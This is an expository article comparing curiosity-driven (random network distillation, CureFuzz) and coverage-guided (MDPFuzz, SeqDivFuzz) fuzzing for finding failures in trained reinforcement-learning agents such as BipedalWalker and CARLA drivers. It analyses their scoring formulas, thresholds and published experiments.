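# Curiosity-driven and multi-objective input selection for testing reinforcement-learning agents, compared with coverage guidance

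## How a trained agent is tested by searching for inputs that make it fail

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after each action. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Such agents park cars, drive on simulated roads and keep humanoid robots upright. An agent can do well on average and still fail badly from particular starting situations, and testers want to find those situations before deployment. According to *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), there are too many possible configurations to enumerate, and checking a single one can take tens of seconds in a simulator.

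Testers often search for failures with a fuzzer, a program that generates many test inputs, mostly by making small random changes to earlier ones, and records which inputs make the agent fail. Researchers disagree about how a fuzzer should pick its next input, particularly whether it should favour situations unlike those it has already tried.

### The agent and its environment

The usual model of this setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state) after the agent acts, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The policy π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is now nearly always a neural network. One run produces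 a trajectory, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the rewards along it add up to the cumulative reward. Training usually uses a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. For testing, the undiscounted total over one run is enough.

One example is BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross a row of obstacles. According to the *Bipedal Walker* page of Gymnasium, an open-source library of reinforcement-learning environments, the state consists of 24 numbers: the angle and speeds of the body, the positions and speeds of the joints, whether each leg touches the ground, and ten distance readings from a laser rangefinder. An action sets four motor speeds, one for each hip and knee. The robot earns reward for moving forward, totaling a little over 300 points by the far end. It loses a small number of points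 for motor effort and 100 points if it falls. The state doesn't include the robot's position on the course, so only the rangefinder can detect the next obstacle in advance.

### Test inputs, failures and faults

The test input is the course, and the tester leaves those 24 numbers alone. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) uses an encoding from earlier work, in which a course is a list of fifteen values, each from 0 to 3, standing for flat ground, a pit, steps or a stump. That makes 4¹⁵ courses, a little over a billion. BipedalWalker is a quick simulator, and in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a benchmark of six testing methods, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran about 445,000 random courses in twelve hours. Even at that pace, running every course would take more than three years. In CARLA, a driving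 simulator where their test input has 66 numbers, they completed only about 2,400 random runs in twelve hours.

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, distinguish the test input from the states that the agent receives. The tester sets up the environment once and changes nothing after the agent's first action. As Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) explained in *MDPFuzz*, editing the scene in the middle of a drive might well make a driving agent swerve, but the frames before and after the edit would be inconsistent, and the resulting failure might be impossible on a real road.

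Testers then apply a pass/fail rule, called the oracle, to each run. In BipedalWalker, a run fails if the robot's body hits the ground. Pang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues both stop the run after 300 steps, whereas Gymnasium's target for the obstacle version allows 2,000. A robot therefore passes if it stays up for the first 300 steps, even if it hasn't finished the course.

The rule does not count every odd decision as an error, because a competent agent recovers from most isolated mistakes. Pang and colleagues tested this by running a driving agent through 1,000 ten-second drives and forcing the steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames. Overriding one frame in a hundred never caused a collision, and overriding half of them caused one in only 11.5% of drives. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does not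 count low reward as a failure either. It counts only catastrophic outcomes, so a robot that shuffles along slowly passes. Definitions of failure differ between studies, which is one reason to be wary of comparing raw failure counts across papers. In CARLA, for example, He and colleagues look for collisions, while Kang and colleagues also fail a car that does not reach its destination within 200 steps.

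A failure is one bad run, and a fault is the defect in the policy that causes it. One fault can cause many failures, because courses similar to one that trips the robot will often trip it in the same way. Unlike ordinary software, a neural network has no faulty line of code that a programmer can point to, so testers have to infer faults from how the failures look. Kang and colleagues grouped the walker's failing trajectories by similarity and inspected examples from two groups. In one, the robot lost its support while moving slowly and pitched forward. In the other, its body tipped back, its legs failed to recover, and it fell backwards. They read these as different root causes, which is plausible, though the published comparison shows only four falls. Terminology in this literature is also loose. Many papers use "crash" to mean failure, and some report a count of failing inputs as a number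 of "faults".

Most of the fuzzers treat the agent as a black box. Pang and colleagues assume that the tester sees the sequence of states and the cumulative reward, but not the network's internals, the transition function T or the reward function R. The policy stays fixed during testing. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) re-implemented Pang and colleagues' fuzzer in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*. They also fixed the simulator's random numbers where they could, so that the same test input always produced the same run. They found no way to do this completely in CARLA, because the other cars turn at random at intersections.

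### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing comes from conventional software testing. Pang and colleagues adapted it to agents, and He and colleagues kept the same skeleton. On BipedalWalker it goes like this:

1. Build a corpus. The fuzzer draws random courses, runs the agent on them and stores them. Each stored course is a seed, and the corpus is the whole set of seeds. Pang and colleagues give this stage two hours; Mazouni and colleagues give it 1,000 runs out of a budget of 5,000.
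2. Choose a seed. Every seed has a score, its energy, and the chance of drawing seed k is E_k / (E₁ + … + E_N). With three seeds of energy 1, 2 and 5, the last one comes up five times in eight.
3. Mutate it. The fuzzer changes at least one of the fifteen values, turning a pit into a stump, say, and checks that the new course is legal.
4. Run the agent on the new course and collect the states and the cumulative reward.
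5. Record the failure or consider keeping the input. If the robot falls, the course goes on the list of failures. If it stays up, the fuzzer either adds the course to the corpus as a new seed or throws it away.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out. Pang and colleagues set the budget at twelve hours, Mazouni and colleagues at a number of runs.

In Pang and colleagues' version, a failing course does not join the corpus, but its parent stays there with its energy unchanged. The fuzzer can therefore draw the parent again and produce a near-copy of the failure it has just recorded.

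Guidance can enter the loop in step 2, where the fuzzer uses energies to choose which seeds to mutate, and in step 5, where it uses a rule to choose which passing inputs to keep. Without guidance at either step, the loop performs blind mutation.

Some guidance seems necessary because a test shows only whether the robot falls, and, as Mazouni and colleagues note, a pass does not show how close the run came to failure. The easiest substitute to obtain is the reward. If the robot earned less on the mutated course than on its parent, it probably struggled there. Pang and colleagues keep such courses, as do He and colleagues. Lin and colleagues doubt that this helps much with good agents, which collect high rewards almost everywhere. In Cart Pole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, every passing run earns the same reward, so the reward cannot be used to rank passing runs. The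 problem is milder in BipedalWalker, where the reward grows with the distance covered.

Novelty guidance also favors inputs whose runs do not resemble earlier runs. MDPFuzz, the fuzzer of Pang and colleagues, fits a probability model to the state sequences of earlier runs and treats a new run as novel if its sequence has a low density under the model. It uses this form of coverage guidance only to decide which inputs to keep. CureFuzz, the fuzzer of He and colleagues, computes a curiosity score from a neural network's prediction error on the states of a run. It uses this score both to decide which inputs to keep and to choose which one to mutate next.

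### Random testing

Random testing uses no corpus. The tester generates each course independently, runs the agent and records the result. This is the natural baseline because it needs almost no design and very little computation to choose inputs. Unlike a guided search, it also gives an unbiased estimate of how often the agent fails on randomly drawn courses. Kang and colleagues drew 1,000 such courses, and their walker failed on 1.6% of them. At that rate, 5,000 random runs would find about 80 failures, so a fuzzer would have to find more than that in the same number of runs to improve on random testing's count.

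They deliberately chose agents with fairly low failure rates, because if an agent fails everywhere, any method will find plenty of failures and the differences between methods disappear. They also complain that papers proposing new fuzzers frequently leave out random testing as a comparison. This is a serious omission because guidance takes computing time. A fuzzer that needs a second of calculation before each run can find more failures than random testing per run but fewer per hour.

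### Why the input must be solvable

A fall counts against the agent only if a better agent could have stayed up. If a wall blocks the course, every robot fails, so the failure doesn't show a fault in this one. A fuzzer that rewards failure will increasingly produce such courses unless the rules exclude them.

Pang and colleagues count a failure as a bug only if the starting state is solvable, meaning that an optimal policy would complete the run from there without entering a failure state. Nobody has an optimal policy for BipedalWalker, so they base their case for solvability on how they build the courses. The first 20 frames are always flat so that the robot cannot fail immediately, and a flat stretch separates any two hurdles so that it can recover. Mazouni and colleagues make the same argument about spacing.

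Kang and colleagues instead check the result by running a second, independently trained policy on each input, and they count a failure only if the second policy completes the task. For the walker, this nearly proves that the course was passable, since another robot has passed it. The check discards a failure when both robots fall, even if a third robot would have crossed. Their second walker failed on none of the random courses, so the check probably discards few real failures there. The check is weaker in CARLA, where the second driver fails 2.5% of random tests. Traffic there also varies from run to run, so the second driver may succeed partly because its traffic was easier.

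Eniser and colleagues, whose method Mazouni and colleagues summarise, test an agent without needing a near-perfect second agent or knowing the best possible behaviour. They make an environment easier and run the same agent again. If the agent solved the original but fails the easier version, something is wrong with its policy.

### Where the positions part

The disagreement over novelty guidance involves three questions, one of which is whether it finds more failures. A search that keeps returning to the same few courses may stop finding new failures, and favoring unfamiliar situations should lead it to untested ones. But unfamiliar situations need not be dangerous, and measuring novelty takes time that could be spent running the agent. The answer could easily differ depending on whether the testing budget is set in hours or in runs.

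Another question is whether the failures are more varied. Mazouni and colleagues argue that a tester should not aim for the largest possible number of failures, because many inputs that trigger similar crashes reveal little about the policy. He and colleagues point out that finding duplicates uses computation that could have uncovered something new. Variety is hard to measure, however, because two courses can differ in all fifteen places and still end in the same forward fall. Xu and colleagues therefore count both novel failures, excluding replays of failures already on record, and the distinct groups of behaviour that the failures cover.

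Developers can retrain a policy on the situations in which it failed, or use the failing runs to train a monitor that warns of a coming fall. Kang and colleagues measured whether the failures were more useful for each purpose. More varied failures are not necessarily more useful, because rare and peculiar falls might score well on any measure of diversity and still be poor material for teaching a robot to walk.

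## The case for state coverage

Most fuzzers for ordinary programs use code coverage to guide their search. The fuzzer records which branches each input executes and keeps an input for further mutation if it reaches code that no earlier input has reached. Tests cannot reveal a bug in a branch that none of them has executed. Two inputs that execute the same code also tend to reveal the same bugs, as He and colleagues point out. They describe fuzzers by Böhme and colleagues that sort inputs into "species" by the behavior they trigger and spend more mutations on inputs from rare species.

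The same argument applies to agents, with states in place of branches. If no test run has put the walker at the edge of a pit with its body tipped back, the tester has no evidence about whether it would recover. A fuzzer should therefore reward inputs that take the agent into states it has not visited.

There is also some reason to expect failures in those states. Kusari (*Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) warns that developers rely on simulator randomness to expose an agent to the whole state space during training, and that in high dimensions this can leave gaps with fatal results. Wan, Li and colleagues (*Coverage-guided fuzzing for deep reinforcement learning systems*, 2024) similarly observe that training often draws on a biased range of settings.

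The argument for state coverage is that untested behavior is unproven, which is hard to deny, and that seeking it out is a quick way to find failures, which could be false. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe the second claim as the assumption underlying coverage-guided testing.

### Counting cells in a grid

Nearly every input to a neural network executes the same code, so code coverage is useless for testing one, and testers have to measure something else. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten randomly picked inputs executed 100% of the code of every network in its experiments but never activated more than 34% of the neurons.

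The simplest candidate is a grid. The tester divides the range of each state variable into bins, and coverage is the share of the resulting cells that the test runs have entered. This works well in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The state consists of two numbers, position and velocity. With twenty bins for each, there are 400 cells, and a tester can quickly see which are still empty.

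Dividing each of BipedalWalker's 24 state variables into ten bins gives 10²⁴ cells. A run of 300 steps enters at most 300 of them. Kang and colleagues completed 445,000 random runs in twelve hours, which could have entered at most 134 million cells, or about one in 10¹⁶. Nearly every run enters new cells, so a fuzzer that keeps each input that reaches a new cell would keep nearly all of them. Using two bins per variable would reduce the grid to about 17 million cells, but a robot leaning slightly forward could then share a cell with one about to hit the ground. Many cells are also physically impossible, so nobody knows what percentage of the grid would count as complete coverage.

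Shi and colleagues, whose 2024 criteria Guo and colleagues summarize, avoid the full grid by also measuring coverage of single state variables and of pairs. With ten bins per variable, the walker would have 240 single bins and 27,600 cells for pairs, which a test campaign could plausibly fill. But a fall may depend on the combination of the body's tilt, the speed of one hip and the distance to the next stump, which coverage of pairs doesn't measure. Shi and colleagues take each variable's range from training, and a separate criterion checks whether the tests reach the edges of that range.

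### How MDPFuzz scores a run

Pang and colleagues rejected discretization because the space of state sequences is too large. They also considered measuring the distance between each new run and every stored one. In CARLA, with runs of 100 steps and 17 numbers per state, comparing one new run took about 5 seconds with 100 stored runs and 157 seconds with 3,000. Scoring it with MDPFuzz's probability model takes 0.25 seconds, regardless of how many runs came before.

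The model is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves:

p(s) = φ₁N(s | μ₁, Σ₁) + … + φ_K N(s | μ_K, Σ_K)

Pang and colleagues use ten curves, each with its own weight φ, center μ and spread Σ. The density p(s) is higher where earlier runs went more often.

A 300-step run of the walker contains 7,200 numbers, too many to model directly. Pang and colleagues use the Markov property to break the run into steps. If the next state depends only on the current one, the density of a whole sequence is

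p(s₀, …, s_M) = p(s₀) × ∏ p(s_t, s_{t+1}) / p(s_t)

with the product running over the steps t = 0 to M − 1. Each ratio is the density of the next state given the current one. MDPFuzz therefore needs only two mixtures, one for single states (24 numbers for the walker) and one for pairs of successive states (48 numbers). A ratio is low when the agent moves on from a state in a way that earlier runs rarely did. A walker that lurches into a familiar posture can therefore count as novel, which a grid over single states would miss.

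The formula is only approximate for the walker, whose state leaves out its position on the course. Two runs can have the same state at one step and different states at the next because one course has a pit just beyond the rangefinder's reach.

The fuzzer also has to keep the mixtures up to date. The standard fitting method, expectation-maximization, would start again from all the data after each new run. Pang and colleagues replace it with DynEM, which stores three running averages for each curve: its weight, the weighted average of the states, and the weighted average of each state multiplied by itself (XXᵀ, a matrix). When a new state X arrives, each average changes by the rule

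new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × w × (1, X or XXᵀ)

where w measures how strongly that curve accounts for X, and γ is 0.01. The center and spread of each curve follow from the three averages, so the fuzzer can discard the states themselves.

The drawback is that the model gradually forgets, because each update multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by 0.99. The published algorithm updates once for every state in a run, so a single 300-step run would cut that weight to 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A model meant to summarize everything seen so far would then mostly reflect the last run. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the released code updates the pair mixture with only a tenth of the states, so the same run would leave earlier evidence with about 74% of its weight.

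### Which inputs MDPFuzz mutates and keeps

In MDPFuzz, the energy of a seed is its sensitivity. The fuzzer perturbs the input slightly, runs the agent again and computes

|r − r_Δ| / ‖Δs‖

where r and r_Δ are the cumulative rewards before and after, and ‖Δs‖ is the size of the perturbation. Suppose that a walker earns 150 points on a course and 90 after a change of size 1. The energy is 60. If another course drops only from 150 to 148, its energy is 2, and the fuzzer is thirty times as likely to mutate the first. The idea is that a large change in reward marks a course on which the agent's behavior is close to tipping over into something else. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a course that becomes much easier after a small change also gets high energy. Each stored seed costs one extra run of the simulator.

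MDPFuzz stores passing inputs that lower the reward, as well as those whose runs have a density below a threshold τ, set at 0.01. In an illustration by Pang and colleagues, a new run has density 0.008, so the fuzzer stores the input. It then updates the mixtures, which raises that run's density to 0.048. Later runs like it are no longer novel, so the fuzzer will store their inputs only if they lower the reward.

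A fuzzer guided only by reward discards a course that the walker crosses comfortably, even if it crosses in an unusual way. MDPFuzz's density rule keeps that course, on the theory that mutating an unusual success further may lead to an unusual failure.

### The original experiments

Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz for twelve hours on each of five systems. Two were driving agents in CARLA, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating an expert. The third was a version of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu built from 45 neural networks. The fourth was Cooperative Navigation, a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without colliding. The fifth was the walker. The failure rates in the last column are calculated from the counts.

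| System | Steps per run | Mutated inputs | Failures | Failure rate per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 100 | 3,587 | 164 | 4.6% |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 200 | 3,160 | 89 | 2.8% |
| ACAS Xu | 100 | 161,628 | 136 | 0.08% |
| Cooperative Navigation | 100 | 530,805 | 80 | 0.015% |
| BipedalWalker | 300 | 6,695 | 129 | 1.9% |

Pang and colleagues found 598 failures in systems that were among the best of their kind, which established that fuzzing could find failures with access to little more than states and rewards. Their result is weaker evidence that guidance helps, because they did not run random testing for comparison. The walker's 1.9% is not far above the 1.6% that Kang and colleagues measured on random courses, with a walker trained by the same algorithm. The two walkers may differ in other ways, but the similar figures are not encouraging for guidance.

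The evidence for coverage itself comes from an ablation in which Pang and colleagues removed the density score, kept the reward rule and started both versions from the same corpus. The version without density found far fewer failures. On ACAS Xu, the two were close for the first four hours. Then the reward-only version found hardly anything new and soon ran out of seeds and stopped, while the full version found 37 more failures in the remaining eight hours.

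That fits the coverage argument, which predicts that a search guided by reward will exhaust its neighborhood and that novelty will lead it elsewhere. But the ablation compares MDPFuzz with a fuzzer that had stopped. A tester whose fuzzer stops would normally draw new random inputs, and the ablation doesn't show that using density works better than that. In their replication, Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the reward-only version did better in most cases.

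Pang and colleagues also plotted the mixture models that the two versions built while testing the CARLA agent, and the one from the density-guided version covered a larger area. This confirms that the guidance works as intended, but it can't show much more, because the plot measures success with the same model that guided the search.

In a more suggestive analysis, they compared the activity of each agent's neurons during failing runs, normal runs and runs from randomly mutated inputs. The failing runs formed a clearly separate group, while the randomly mutated runs mostly mixed with the normal ones. If failures occur alongside unusual internal activity, searching for unusual states seems sensible. However, a falling robot senses different things from a walking one, so some separation was bound to appear, and it may not be visible before the fall begins.

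### A product of three hundred factors

The density score has a numerical problem because its formula multiplies about 300 ratios for a 300-step run. If p(s₀) is 1 and every ratio is 0.9, so that each step is slightly unusual, the product is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If every ratio is 1.1, it is about 3 × 10¹². The two scores are 26 orders of magnitude apart, although the runs differ only modestly at each step.

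The threshold of 0.01 is in that gap. A run scores exactly 0.01 if the geometric mean of its ratios is 0.985, but a slightly different mean gives a score far from 0.01, so almost no runs score near the threshold. For a given task, it may well classify nearly all runs as novel or nearly none. In the first case, the fuzzer stores practically every passing input. In the second, it behaves like the reward-only version but also spends time computing densities.

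The threshold also has no natural value, because the ratios are densities, which can exceed 1 and depend on the units of measurement. If the tester recorded one of the walker's angles in degrees instead of radians, a perfectly fitted model would give ratios smaller by a factor of about 57. Over 300 steps, the product would shrink by more than 500 orders of magnitude, even though the robot's behavior was the same.

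The score also depends on run length. With a constant ratio of 0.9, a run of 100 steps scores about 3 × 10⁻⁵, a billion times the score of the 300-step run. A simple fix would be to divide the logarithm of the product by the number of steps, which would put runs of different lengths on one scale. The threshold would still need tuning for each task.

Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the released code instead caps every ratio at 1, as if the densities were probabilities. This prevents enormous scores, but familiar steps can no longer make up for unfamiliar ones, and the product can never rise as the run goes on. If 30 of the 300 steps have a ratio of 0.8 and the rest reach the cap, the score is about 0.001, well below the threshold.

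Experiments with MDPFuzz test one fragile way of measuring coverage, so a poor result might be due to the measurement rather than the idea of coverage itself.

### Stopping familiar runs early

SeqDivFuzz, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, uses similarity between state sequences to save simulator time. As Kang and colleagues describe it, an inference module predicts during each run whether the sequence of states will be diverse. If the sequence resembles those of earlier runs, the fuzzer ends the run and moves on to another input.

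MDPFuzz computes its score only after a run has finished, so a redundant run takes as long as an informative one. Suppose that half of all runs are redundant and that SeqDivFuzz detects and stops them a third of the way through. The average run then takes two-thirds as long as a full one, and the tester can start one and a half times as many in the same period, before accounting for the time spent judging them. The gain is largest where simulation is slow, as in CARLA.

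Stopping a run early is risky because a run that starts like earlier ones may still end differently. Every BipedalWalker course starts with the same flat stretch, so all runs look alike at first, and judging them too early would discard good courses. If the fuzzer stops a run at step 100, it also can't find a fall at step 250. SeqDivFuzz relies more heavily on the coverage argument than MDPFuzz does, because it stops runs that resemble earlier ones without finding out how they end. In the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, it did well on the diversity of the failures it found, so this approach seems to work in at least one respect.

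### Whether coverage tracks failure

The main objection to coverage guidance is that reaching new states may have little to do with finding failures. The walker can cross many unfamiliar arrangements of low steps without trouble, yet fall repeatedly at one kind of pit. A fuzzer that searches for new states will spend much of its time testing arrangements of steps.

Most of the direct evidence concerns a different measure, neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons that become active during testing. *DeepXplore* introduced it in the hope that it would do for networks what code coverage does for programs. *DeepXplore* found that pursuing neuron coverage made the generated inputs more diverse, but later results were less favorable. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated 2,095 test suites for image classifiers and steering networks. In most of their configurations,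 higher neuron coverage came with fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicates and extends work by Yan and colleagues, who found that a coverage-driven method uncovered fewer defects than one that follows the network's gradients.

*Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, 2020) examines the relationship between neuron coverage and reward in two deep Q-networks, which estimate the long-term reward of each possible action. Each network was trained on Mountain Car for five rounds of 1,000 episodes, with 20 test episodes after every training episode that reached the goal. The first network activated an average of 95% of its neurons over training and the second 86%, but the first reached the goal in 42% of its test episodes and the second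 in 77%. The correlation between neuron coverage and reward was −0.06 in the first network and −0.56 in the second. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that broad exploration activates many neurons but also includes many actions that do not help the car reach its goal.

The study's conclusion that neuron coverage is not sufficient for judging such networks seems right, but the study is weak evidence against coverage-guided testing. It measured reward and did not use coverage to search for failures. The correlations also appear to come from training episodes, when the networks were still changing and often acting at random. In the second network, high coverage went with low reward, so favoring high coverage would lead a tester toward the bad runs they are looking for. The result for the first network is more disappointing, because a correlation of −0.06 gives no guidance either way.

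The best defence of state coverage is that it does not depend on neurons. A state records where the robot was and how it was moving, whereas a neuron's activity has no agreed meaning. Pang et al. chose states partly because neuron coverage usually treats each neuron separately and ignores how one moment leads to the next. He et al. cite a related finding that, for image classifiers, a measure of the inputs' geometric diversity was better at detecting faults than coverage criteria based on the network's internals, and took less computing time. *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* starts from studies in which raising neuron coverage brought no benefit or did harm, and proposes selecting an agent's test cases from a learned model of its environment.

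Defenders of state coverage can also argue that it helps testers judge whether testing was adequate, a use that Guo and colleagues distinguish from steering a search. When a campaign finds no failures, the tester can't tell from that result alone whether the agent is sound or the tests were narrow. A map of visited states can at least show what the tests left out. This argument holds even if coverage turns out to be a poor guide to failures. It has limits, though, because an agent that passes through a region safely once may fail there the next time, just as a program can execute a faulty line many times before the fault shows.

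### Recent arguments for state coverage

*Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) extends research on neuron coverage to language models. For reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues list only two sets of criteria based on the agent's neurons, states or actions, one by Trujillo and colleagues and one by Shi and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also list as an open problem how coverage of a network's structure relates to the goals of testing.

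The most forceful recent case for state coverage comes from outside reinforcement learning, in *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Most benchmarks for language-model agents that operate software check only whether the agent completed its task, which reveals little about the situations it passed through. Yin and colleagues argue that the diversity of the environment's states should be a coverage objective in its own right, because serious failures often appear only after a long series of valid actions.

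They demonstrate this on a chess program with a planted memory bug. Language models read the program's source code, choose which variables define its state and write the mutation rules, and the fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new state. In two hours it reached more than 100,000 distinct board positions, 929 times as many as AFL++, a standard fuzzer guided by code coverage. Its typical game lasted about 25 moves, compared with three or fewer for AFL++. AFL++ still had slightly higher code coverage because it had thoroughly exercised the code that rejects illegal moves, so a tester looking only at code coverage would have preferred it.

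This shows that the choice of what to cover matters, but it's less helpful for deciding how to test a walking robot or a driving agent. The fuzzer tested a chess program, not a trained policy. It also had mutation rules that produced legal moves, which the standard fuzzer lacked, so the gain can't all be credited to state feedback. Chess positions are discrete, so the fuzzer can check exactly whether it has seen one before. The 24 numbers that describe a walking robot's state almost never repeat exactly, so the tester has to decide how different a state must be to count as new.

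## The case for curiosity

A grid measures novelty with bins and MDPFuzz measures it with ten bell-shaped curves, and someone has to choose the number of bins or curves in advance. Curiosity instead scores a state by the error a neural network makes on it after training on states from earlier runs. The network is usually accurate on states like those it trained on, so a large error suggests that a state is new.

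CureFuzz takes this idea from research on training agents and uses it to test an agent whose training is over. In *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) instead reward agents for exploring a video game so that they test the game.

### Predicting a random network

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) is about training agents to play games in which rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in a maze of rooms, hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next. A common remedy is to give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. With few states, the bonus can be 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state. In a large state space, n is 0 or 1 nearly everywhere, so the counts are little help. The same problem makes a grid useless for the walker.

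Their method uses two neural networks. The target network T has random weights that never change, and it converts a state s into a list of numbers that mean nothing in themselves. The predictor network P receives the same state, and training adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to the target's. The novelty of the state is the squared error

‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

Suppose the target converts one posture of the walker into (0.8, −0.3). An untrained predictor outputs (0.1, 0.2), so the error is 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. After training on many runs with similar postures, the predictor outputs (0.7, −0.2), and the error is 0.02. If the walker never tipped backwards over a pit in earlier runs, that state would probably still produce a large error.

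He, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning from the Test* why the error in predicting a random network's outputs can measure how unfamiliar a state is. A network with random weights is still a continuous function, so it gives similar outputs for similar states. A predictor that has learned the outputs for some postures will therefore be roughly right about the postures in between. If the target were a table with a separate random entry for every state, learning one entry would not help predict its neighbors, and all unseen states would have similarly large errors.

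Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on many zeros and a varying number of images of another digit, then measured the error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of training images of that digit rose, much as a bonus based on visit counts would. Standard training also did not make the predictors match the target on every input, which is possible in principle and would leave no input counted as new.

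They chose to predict a random target network's output instead of the next state because an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state is drawn to events that nobody can predict, such as static on a television screen. The target network always gives the same output for the same state, so a familiar state stops earning a bonus even if chance decides when it appears. In CARLA, other cars turn at random at intersections, so a score based on predicting the next state could stay high at every intersection. He and colleagues introduce CureFuzz's mechanism as a prediction of the states that follow, but their algorithm uses the random target, which avoids this problem.

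The method also takes little computation. Scoring a state takes one pass through each network, and learning from it takes one training step. The computation per state doesn't grow with the number of runs, because the fuzzer uses the predictor's weights instead of looking up earlier states.

Some evidence suggests that novelty accompanies danger. Burda and colleagues found that an agent given only a novelty bonus, with no reward from the game, consistently found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. They also plotted the bonus over one episode and labeled the peaks, many of which came when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or got past a difficult obstacle. This is the paper's most encouraging result for testers, but it comes from a single episode of a game full of enemies and traps. An agent that walks well could pass through many novel states on an unfamiliar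 but easy course without any risk of falling.

### How CureFuzz chooses its inputs

He and colleagues use two small networks with the same architecture. After running the agent on a new course, the fuzzer goes through the states in order. It computes the error on each state and then trains the predictor on that state. The curiosity score i is the average error over the M states of the run:

i = (1/M) × Σ ‖T(s_t) − P(s_t)‖²

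The fuzzer keeps a passing course as a new seed when i exceeds a preset threshold or when the robot earns less reward than it did on the parent course. The predictor also trains on failing runs, so a later run that resembles a recorded failure gets a lower score.

This rule for keeping inputs closely resembles that of MDPFuzz, with prediction error in place of density. The two fuzzers differ more in how they choose which seed to mutate. MDPFuzz uses only sensitivity, while CureFuzz combines three quantities:

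E = exp(−αr) + exp(βi) + γr′

Here E is the energy of the seed, r is the cumulative reward, i is the curiosity score and r′ is the sensitivity. The tester sets the scaling factors α, β and γ. A low reward raises the first term, on the assumption that courses where the agent does badly are close to courses where it fails. Novelty raises the second term, so the fuzzer mutates seeds that produce unusual runs more often.

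He and colleagues call the sensitivity term "robustness", although a high value means a small change has a large effect. The fuzzer perturbs the seed slightly, runs the agent again and measures the distance between the final states of the two runs. Like the sensitivity measure in MDPFuzz, this requires an extra run for each seed scored.

Comparing final states can reveal differences that don't show up in the rewards. A robot that falls on its back may earn the same reward as one that falls on its face. But if a robot stays up, its final state depends partly on where it is in its stride. Two healthy runs that stop with opposite legs forward would have quite different final states, so the fuzzer would treat the course as sensitive.

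### What the average hides

Averaging keeps CureFuzz's scores on the same scale for short and long runs, whereas MDPFuzz's product of 300 ratios can change by many orders of magnitude with the length of the run. However, averaging also hides brief novelty.

He and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but a made-up example shows it. In a 300-step run, 10 states have an error of 1.0 and the other 290 have an error of 0.01. The curiosity score is (10 + 2.9) / 300 = 0.043. In another run, every state is mildly unusual and has an error of 0.05, so the score is 0.05. CureFuzz counts the second run as more novel. With a threshold between the two scores, it would discard the first run unless the reward had also dropped.

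A tester would probably have preferred to keep the first course. Ten very strange states in a row may mean that the robot stumbled and only just recovered, and a slightly harder course might make it fall. The fuzzer could instead score each run by its highest error, which would give scores of 1.0 and 0.05. A single odd rangefinder reading could then dominate the score, so averaging the ten highest errors might be better. Burda and colleagues did not have to reduce a run to a single score, because their agent receives the bonus at each step and can learn which actions led to a high bonus.

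The average also ignores the order of states, which MDPFuzz partly captures by modeling pairs of successive states. For the walker, this loses little information because each state already includes the speeds of the body and joints.

### Scales and thresholds

The energy formula adds two exponentials to a distance, and the balance between them depends heavily on the scaling factors. If α is 0.1, a seed with a cumulative reward of −100 has a first term of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Such a reward is ordinary in Mountain Car, where the agent loses one point per step. If β is 1 and the curiosity score is 0.05, the second term is only 1.05, so curiosity has practically no influence on which seed the fuzzer draws.

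With the same α, the reward term can almost vanish on BipedalWalker, where it is 0.007 for a seed with a reward of 50. The curiosity term still barely separates the seeds, because curiosity scores of 0.043 and 0.05 give terms of 1.04 and 1.05. Most of the difference between seeds would come from the sensitivity term. Raising β to 100 would change the curiosity terms to 74 and 148, and the fuzzer would then strongly favor the more novel seed.

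These values are illustrative. He and colleagues do not state the ones they used, and the README of their public code, soarsmu's *ICSE-2024 Replication Package for CUREFUZZ*, does not list them either. Readers therefore can't tell from either how much curiosity counted in choosing seeds.

Burda and colleagues found that the size of the prediction error varied greatly between environments and over the course of training, so they divided the bonus by a running estimate of its spread. They also rescaled each input variable to a common range, and called this step crucial because a fixed random network can't adapt to the scale of its data. Without rescaling, a variable with a large range could determine most of the target's output, and novelty in the others would add little to the bonus. The description of CureFuzz by He and colleagues mentions neither step.

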